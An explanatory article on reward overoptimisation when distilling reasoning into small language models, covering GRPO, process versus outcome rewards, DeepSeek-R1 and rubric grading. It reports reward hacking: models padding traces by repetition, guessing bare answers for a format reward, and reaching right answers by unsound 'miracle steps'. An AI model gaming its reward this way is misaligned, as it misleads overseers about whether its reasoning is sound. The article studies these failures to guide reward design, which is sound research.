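# Reward overoptimisation in reasoning distillation: final-answer rewards and structured step rewards

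## Teaching a smaller model to reason, and what overoptimising a reward means

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model, the *student*, to solve problems as a larger model, the *teacher*, does. A good student is cheap to run, and its owner can keep it on private machines and retrain it often. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives these as the main reasons for doing this.

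Measuring whether a student model reasons well is hard, so trainers optimise something easier to compute, such as the share of correct final answers, the length or layout of the text, or its agreement with what the teacher would write. Any of these measures can rise while the reasoning stays the same or gets worse.

### One problem, three training signals

Pencils cost $2 for three. Maya buys twelve and pays with a $10 note. How much change does she get?

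A teacher might write that twelve pencils make four sets of three, that four sets cost 4 × $2 = $8, and that $10 − $8 leaves $2. The text between the question and the final answer is the *reasoning trace*. The trainer can have the student copy that text, check only whether the student's final answer is $2, or check for the steps (four sets, $8 spent, $2 left).

Now suppose the student writes "12 − 10 = 2, so the change is $2". It has subtracted dollars from pencils and got the right number by luck. A solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning is a *false positive*. The answer check gives this one full marks, though a grader who looks for the steps would give it almost nothing.

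### Learning by imitation

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the trainer takes the question and the teacher's trace, and adjusts the student's parameters so that each token of the trace becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise is

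loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ the teacher's token at position t, and π the probability the student gives it. If the student already gives "four" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training thus pulls hardest on the tokens the student thought least likely, whether they carry the argument or only the phrasing. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

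SFT has a second weakness, which Song and Zheng (2026) put at the centre of *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. During SFT the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own. Once it has written "12 − 10", nothing in the teacher's trace shows how to recover, because the teacher never made that mistake. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from earlier work on imitation learning: a small error rate ε on the expert's path can build up to a total error of order εT² over T decisions. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so T can be large.

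*On-policy distillation* is a response to this. The student writes the text, and the teacher scores each token. The usual score is the log of the teacher's probability for the token minus the log of the student's. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token scores −2.3.

That score, averaged over the student's own text and with its sign reversed, is a *KL divergence*, the standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P − log Q over samples from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The order of P and Q matters. SFT on a teacher's text amounts to minimising the divergence with the teacher as P ("forward KL"), which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. On-policy distillation uses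 the student as P ("reverse KL"), which penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. If the student is too small to match the teacher exactly, the two objectives lead it to different approximations of the teacher.

On-policy distillation can be very efficient. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, for a student that scored 55.0% on a competition mathematics test after SFT. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920 hours. The company also calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour the teacher rates as probable. This does not guarantee that the behaviour is good, and experiments on "teacher hacking" have found students whose agreement with the teacher improved while their quality fell. One of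 the company's examples also suggests a limit of token-level scores. A student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the preceding text.

### Learning by trial and score

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the student learns from its own answers instead of copying text. It writes several complete answers to each question, and a rule or a model gives each answer a numerical score, called the *reward*. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable.

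*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles what counts as high by comparing answers to the same question with one another. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ … r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

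Suppose a group has four answers to the pencil problem: the sound one, the false positive, and two that end at $8 and $6. An answer check gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The tokens of "12 − 10 = 2" get the same advantage as those of the correct working. If a grader read the steps and failed the false positive, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the sound answer and −0.58 for the false positive. When all the answers in a group score the same, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing.

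GRPO also penalises KL divergence between the student and a reference copy, usually the model before RL. *DeepSeekMath* describes such penalties as the standard way to avoid optimising a reward too far. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. MATH marks only final answers, so the gain does not show how many of the additional correct answers came from sound reasoning.

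It also does not show whether the student can solve new kinds of questions. *Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the student has become more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer, and has not started solving others.

### What the score looks at

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for combining kinds of reward, gives the common view that outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game as long as the checker is trustworthy, but sparse. Thinking Machines illustrates this sparsity with a student that answers 21 to an arithmetic question. The reward shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the student did the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error. Sparsity slows training, but the more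 serious problem here is that the reward ignores the student's working. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

A *heuristic reward* comes from a simple rule about the text. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, names two common types, format rewards for putting the reasoning and answer in the required layout and length rewards for making traces longer or shorter. Developers usually add them to an outcome reward, and a model can easily satisfy them in unhelpful ways. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was first fine-tuned on traces from the larger QwQ-32B-Preview and then rewarded partly by length. With enough training, it lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself.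 A penalty on repeated phrases gave shorter traces and better results. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a problem in a model that answers questions about long videos, caused by a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward. Early in training, the model learned that a bare answer, even a random guess, safely earned the format reward, whereas using the actions available to it risked a formatting error and a score of zero, so the developers dropped the format reward.

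Both episodes are *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Neither required cunning, because an easy way to score highly was available and training led to it.

A *process reward* scores each step of a solution. The scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a separate model trained on labelled examples to judge which steps are correct. In GRPO's version, the trainer normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for all steps that end at or after it. This summation later turned out to be a method that could be gamed. *Structured reward* is the wider term for any score built by splitting a solution into parts and judging each one. The parts may be sub-problems, steps, or the items of a rubric (a marking scheme), and the judge may be a PRM, a general language model, or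 a comparison with the teacher's own steps.

The case for looking at steps goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems and paid people to check the working. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a version trained by RL on final answers alone and 22.3% for one trained by SFT on human-written solutions. But among problems with a correct answer, the RL version made at least one mistake in its working 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the SFT version. When a reward model picked the best of 96 solutions, these rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, respectively.

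These rates are noisy. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake and rises to 22.8% if only one did. However, Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models only on final-answer labels, and found that the models' scores matched human judgements of the steps better than they matched the labels. RL against such a model reduced the rate of faulty working to 5.5%. So a reward model trained on answers can generalise to some extent to judging steps, at least on easy arithmetic, though the team thought the effect might be specific to that dataset.

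*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each choose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Those trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every size of training set. However, choosing among 500 finished solutions optimises the score much less strongly than training against it does, and a process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that makes errors. Research on overoptimisation set out to measure how far a learned score can be optimised before it stops being a reliable guide to quality.

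### Overoptimisation

The *proxy* is the score that training optimises. The *gold measure* is the quality the proxy is meant to stand for. In the problem about Maya's pencils, the proxy might be whether the answer is 2, and the gold measure whether the solution is sound. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the proxy so far that the gold measure stops improving or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

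Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied general instruction-following, where the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgements throughout a long optimisation run would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

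They optimised with RL and with *best-of-n*, which samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With the starting model's score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

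- for RL, R(d) = d(α − β log d)
- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL law has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they warn that it probably fails near that point.

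Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, values made up for illustration. Under the RL law the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, where the KL divergence, d², is about 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero when log d = α/β = 2, at d ≈ 7.39, or a KL divergence of about 54.6 nats.

| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward under the RL law |
|---|---|---|
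| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

By the last row, the model is well below where it started. The top of the curve is quite flat. The gold reward stays within a tenth of its peak from 4 to 16 nats, so even someone who could see the gold score could easily miss the early part of the decline. The position of the peak is also sensitive to β, and moves out to about 20 nats when β = 0.4.

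With the same coefficients, the best-of-n law peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1, which corresponds to choosing among about six or seven answers. This does not show how the two methods compare, because their real coefficients differ. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or damage, and they advise against using KL to compare methods.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from their data illustrates the averages. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold standard was also a model of human judgement,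 and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between the gold labels and what people really want.

If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting hard on the proxy would select partly for noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so such noise alone can't explain why it does. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

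Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more resistant to overoptimisation. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The team cautions that this result may depend on their settings, but it is a reason not to assume that the KL penalty in GRPO prevents overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since found, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gold gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Past K ≈ log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks harm. Collecting more labels raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

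Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and the change in the model's own probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarising online posts, with GPT-4 as judge. Quality again rose and then fell, and Gao's RL law fitted the curve. Under loose KL limits, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. They attribute the decline to the training pairs, which many different models fit equally well, including some that favour answers absent from the data. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, study one symptom, in which the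 preferred and rejected answers both become less probable. They reduce it with a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability near its starting value.

How much of this carries over to reasoning distillation depends on the reward. PRMs and other learned graders are close to Gao's setting and are likely to fail in similar ways. An answer check, however, does not become less reliable as the student's solutions become less familiar, because the correct answer stays the same. It differs from the gold measure from the first training step because it ignores the working, so accuracy might climb for an entire run while the share of sound solutions stays the same. There is no particular reason to expect the gold measure to peak at 7 nats, or to peak at all.

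So when judging a new reward, asking what the score measures and what can raise it without better reasoning is more useful than looking at the fitted curves. An answer check on Maya's pencils measures whether the last number is 2, and subtracting dollars from pencils will raise the score.

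## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding the final answer and copying the teacher's traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and six smaller models trained on its traces. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers, then trained the smaller models to copy text it had filtered for correct answers. It did not reward individual reasoning steps at any stage. The results make a strong case for keeping training signals simple.

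### Two rules for the teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO to a 671-billion-parameter base model without first fine-tuning that model on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and two rules scored them. The accuracy reward compared the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning was between a pair of tags. The two rewards had equal weight, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. In the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they left the reasoning unconstrained because human-defined patterns might limit what the model could discover.

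R1-Zero's tags were easy to produce and did not interfere with reasoning, so weighting the format and accuracy rewards equally was less risky than it may look after FrameThinker, whose model fell back on giving bare answers in the right format. Once every answer in a group has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean.

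Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, though the model was not rewarded for using them. The KL penalty could have done little to hold the model near its starting point, because its coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Protection against overoptimisation therefore depended on how reliably the answers were checked.

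DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It did include 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace and was often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable traces and added a heuristic reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter student, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores held up, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because it made the traces easier to read.

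### The case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using a PRM. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", for which the paper cites Gao and colleagues, and retraining the PRM takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek acknowledges that a PRM is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but found its advantages in large-scale RL too small to justify the extra computation.

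The first two objections apply to any structured reward, and the later cases in this field are largely attempts to get round them. The evidence for the third does not establish that PRMs inevitably lead to reward hacking. The paper gives no scores for its PRM experiments, and says that their failure does not show the approach to be unworkable. The hacking it documents involved a different kind of reward model, which scored general answers for helpfulness. During training, that reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage. The rising reward and falling performance match the pattern Gao and colleagues measured and make the worry about PRMs reasonable, but they do not show how soon a PRM would fail or whether a better way of using its scores would prevent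 it.

### Six students and 800,000 samples

To make the students' training data, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set had 804,745 samples, nearly half of them mathematics. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

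The answer check was thus used again as a filter, and a false positive could enter the student models' training data. As a partial safeguard, DeepSeek-V3 compared the sampled answer with a reference for questions that simple rules could not mark, and an example prompt included an instruction to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

The students were existing Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. They received two or three epochs of SFT and no RL afterwards. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not write long traces. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 55.5%. The smallest student stayed well behind GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and on programming (16.9% against 32.9%).

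DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well by RL alone as by copying the teacher's traces. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, and compared it with the student of the same size.

| Test (pass@1, %) | RL without a teacher | Copying R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
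| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Copying the teacher's traces beat RL on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on the hardest mathematics. Smaller models did even worse under RL. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers lengthened. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

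This is a good reason for anyone with a strong teacher to start with its traces. The comparison leaves out the processor time spent on the teacher, which DeepSeek puts at 147,000 hours, including data preparation. Neither model received step rewards, so the table can't show whether they would have helped. All four benchmarks check only final answers or whether code passes its tests.

Researchers soon adopted this reward design under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a fixed rule checks the answer and sets the reward. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) places R1 and Qwen3 in a line that began with OpenAI's o1, and lists several later variants of the method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, add a teacher but still use a reward of 1 for a correct answer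 and 0 for a wrong one. Answer checks remained standard in research in 2026, but this is only indirect evidence about the year's leading open models, whose developers may combine these checks with other rewards.

### How much a total can reveal about the steps

An answer check gives one number for a solution that may have hundreds of steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from that number alone does not require far more data than learning from a score for every step.

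In their setting, a solution has H steps. At each one the learner is in some state s, takes an action a and earns a true reward r*(s, a). Process supervision records every one of these rewards. Outcome supervision records only their sum, R. Given a fixed collection of solutions with their totals, the learner can look for a step-reward function r̂ that makes

Σ (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

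as small as possible, where the outer sum runs over the solutions. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards, after which any algorithm designed for step-labelled data can take over.

r̂ may get the totals right but divide the credit wrongly among the steps. The error would show when a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) combined the steps differently. The guarantee must therefore depend on how well the old data cover what the new policy does, which can be measured in two ways. *Trajectory coverage* is the largest ratio of a whole solution's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *State-action coverage* is the same ratio for a single action in a single state.

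The trajectory ratio and the state-action ratio can differ greatly. Suppose there are 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the old policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the new policy always picks the first. The new policy's only solution had a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ under the old policy, so the trajectory ratio is about a million. If the state is just the step number, the state-action ratio is 2.

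Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, Ĵ(π) is the total that r̂ predicts, C is the state-action ratio, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of solutions in the data. The sign ≲ omits a constant. If the solutions become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many of them for the same guarantee. The number needed therefore grows polynomially with solution length, whereas an argument from trajectory coverage could have given exponential growth. In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision. The paper suggests that if step labels work better in practice, the algorithms are probably the reason.

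The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and, in its basic form, that the data cover every policy the algorithm might produce. A language model's state is usually the whole text so far, so the last state and action identify the entire solution, and the two ratios become equal. The comparison with process supervision still holds, because the same ratio applies to step-labelled data, but the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for language models.

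For reasoning distillation, the definition of R matters more. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If a step that subtracts dollars from pencils earns nothing, the solution's total is low, and the learner can work out why. A real answer check returns 1 for the same solution because it checks only the final answer. No amount of data will let a learner recover the quality of the steps from totals that do not include it. Jia and colleagues mention catching such mistakes as one attraction of process supervision, but their theorem is about the amount of data and does not apply when the total is not the sum of the step rewards.

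### Whether answer checks favour sound reasoning

Rewarding correct final answers might still improve the reasoning indirectly, if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, meaning reasoning that is both accurate and complete. Let α be the probability that a sound solution ends in the correct answer, and β the probability that an unsound one does. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the average advantages are

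- for sound solutions, (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for unsound solutions, (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common on average, although the reward never looks at it.

Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are sound, that sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time. Then μ is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49. The average advantage is +1.00 for sound solutions and −0.43 for unsound ones. Unsound solutions that reach the correct answer still get +1.20, the same as sound solutions that do. The average for unsound solutions is negative only because most of them reach a wrong answer.

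The average over all unsound solutions can hide a shortcut that often succeeds. If one shortcut reaches the correct answer 80% of the time, its average advantage in this example is +0.79, so training would spread it even while unsound solutions as a group declined. As it spread, β would rise. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers weaken. Their theorem does not prove this, and whether it happens presumably depends on how many effective shortcuts the questions allow. *Implicitly incentivises* is also a weaker claim than *ensures*, a distinction reflected in the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

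The experiments address a dispute about pass@k. Earlier work had found that RL on answer checks raised pass@1 but that the base models caught up at large k, which suggested that RL taught them nothing new. Wen and colleagues reply that a base model with hundreds of attempts collects many correct answers by bad reasoning. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.)

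They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on answer checks. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k at moderately large k, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K they tested, up to 1,024. When they ran this kind of training themselves, sound reasoning became more common from the early stages, including on questions outside the training set.

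This is direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning behind them, and it weakens the idea that outcome rewards teach only lucky guessing. However, the result depends heavily on the judge. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1, and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. They count incomplete reasoning as incorrect, so a judge that too readily marked terse solutions as incomplete could favour the RL-trained model for writing more. The RL-trained model could also improve on the base model and still produce a good deal of unsound reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues' RL model did.

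### What a student takes from a trace

The success of R1's students leaves open what they learned from the teacher's traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the traces and measured how much each kind of damage reduced the performance of models trained on them.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview. In some versions of the data, they altered the content. They substituted traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced a share of the digits with random ones, which can produce lines like "1+1=3", or removed words such as "wait" and "but". In other versions, they altered the structure. A second language model divided each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction, and the researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them or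 inserted others. They left the tidy solution at the end of each trace unchanged. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
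| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Training the student on traces with wrong answers gave about two thirds of the benefit of training it on correct ones. There was no benefit when the steps were in the wrong order, even though the teacher had written every sentence. Training on only the final explanation left the student worse than before. A student apparently learns less from a clean solution than from a record of trying something, finding the error and going back.

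The claim in the paper's title that "structure, not content, is what matters" goes too far, because the student could hardly solve anything when every digit was random. Traces with wrong answers may also contain mostly good work and one slip, so they are a mild test of bad content. Mild damage to the structure isn't clearly worse than damage to the content either, since shuffling a third of the steps lowered scores about as much as randomising 70% of the digits. Small gaps in the table are weak evidence anyway. AIME has only 30 questions, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between training on traces with correct answers and training on traces with wrong ones. The loss from shuffling all the steps is stronger evidence because it appears on all four tests.

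One student in this experiment shows that a proxy can rise while the performance it stands for falls. Li and colleagues trained this student on traces with 67% of the steps deleted. It used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average score was 53.5%, about three points lower than before training. A heuristic reward for length or reflective words would have rated it highly.

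If traces with wrong answers are nearly as useful as those with correct ones, as the experiment suggests, then DeepSeek's filter for correct answers probably contributed less to the students' success than the teacher's way of organising its work. Under SFT, the student learns this organisation only as a by-product of predicting every token. RLKD, which rewards the student for following the teacher's sequence of sub-problems, later improved on students distilled from R1.

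### A concise teacher and a weaker student

The experiments on distilled reinforcement learning by Wang and colleagues show how a simple rule can do harm indirectly. The student model generates its own answers and receives a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, as in ordinary GRPO. The teacher's probabilities then determine how credit is divided among the tokens of each correct answer. For each token, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's, limits the ratio to between 1/3 and 3, and rescales it so that the weights in one answer have a geometric mean of 1. It then multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. In incorrect answers all weights are 1, so the teacher has no influence there.

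Wang and colleagues compared two Qwen3 teachers with 8 billion parameters, both trained with GRPO, one of them with an added length penalty. The penalty seemed to shorten answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Across ten mathematics tests, the concise teacher averaged 58.92% and the ordinary teacher 58.98%, while the concise teacher's answers were about 14% shorter, at 4,356 tokens against 5,036.

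They then used each teacher to train a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter student. The copy taught by the ordinary teacher scored 58.96%, and the copy taught by the concise teacher scored 56.88%. The concise teacher's student did worse than the other on nine of the ten tests. It also scored lower than a student trained with GRPO and no teacher, which reached 57.40%.

They suggest that the larger model could skip steps that the smaller one needed. Suppose the student solves a problem after checking a sum, and gives the first token of that check a probability of 0.4. If the concise teacher gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, which the method raises to its lower limit of 1/3. Before rescaling, the token gets a third of the credit it would get in ordinary GRPO, even though the check may be the reason the answer was correct. Over many answers, the student learns to check less.

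This account fits the numbers, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism, and they compared only one pair of teachers at one student size. The two-point gap could shrink if the experiment were repeated. Even so, the damage did not show up in the teacher's own results, so a developer choosing between the two teachers on accuracy and cost would have picked the concise one.

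## Correct answers from unsound reasoning, and a rubric that grades the working

In the pencil example, GRPO with an answer check gave the lucky answer the same advantage as the sound one. The four advantages, +1, +1, −1 and −1, would have been the same if both correct answers had come from sound working, and sampling more solutions would not help.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that reach correct answers through unsound reasoning in competition mathematics. They tried to prevent this by using a small model to mark each solution against a rubric written for that question. They trained their student models with PPO, an RL method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average. When the reward depends only on the final answer,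 neither method can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer.

### Six kinds of false positive

As a baseline, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 problems with an outcome reward. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024 and three other mathematics benchmarks. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of ways that faulty solutions still reached the correct answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions, and the team used their labels to settle on six types.

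| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
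| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |

These faults are not equally serious. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives a school-level example of an error that does not matter. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculated that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in that hour, dropped the minus sign, and divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 to get four hours. A marker might deduct a point, but the method is right. Cancelling the sixes is invalid and would turn 26/63 into 2/3. A count of false positives treats the two errors alike, so the importance of a fall in the total depends on which type became rarer.

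Faulty steps are common in solutions with correct answers. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had a language model judge every step. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. An outcome reward would have reinforced all of these wrong steps, which made up 18.2% of the steps in the 388 solutions.

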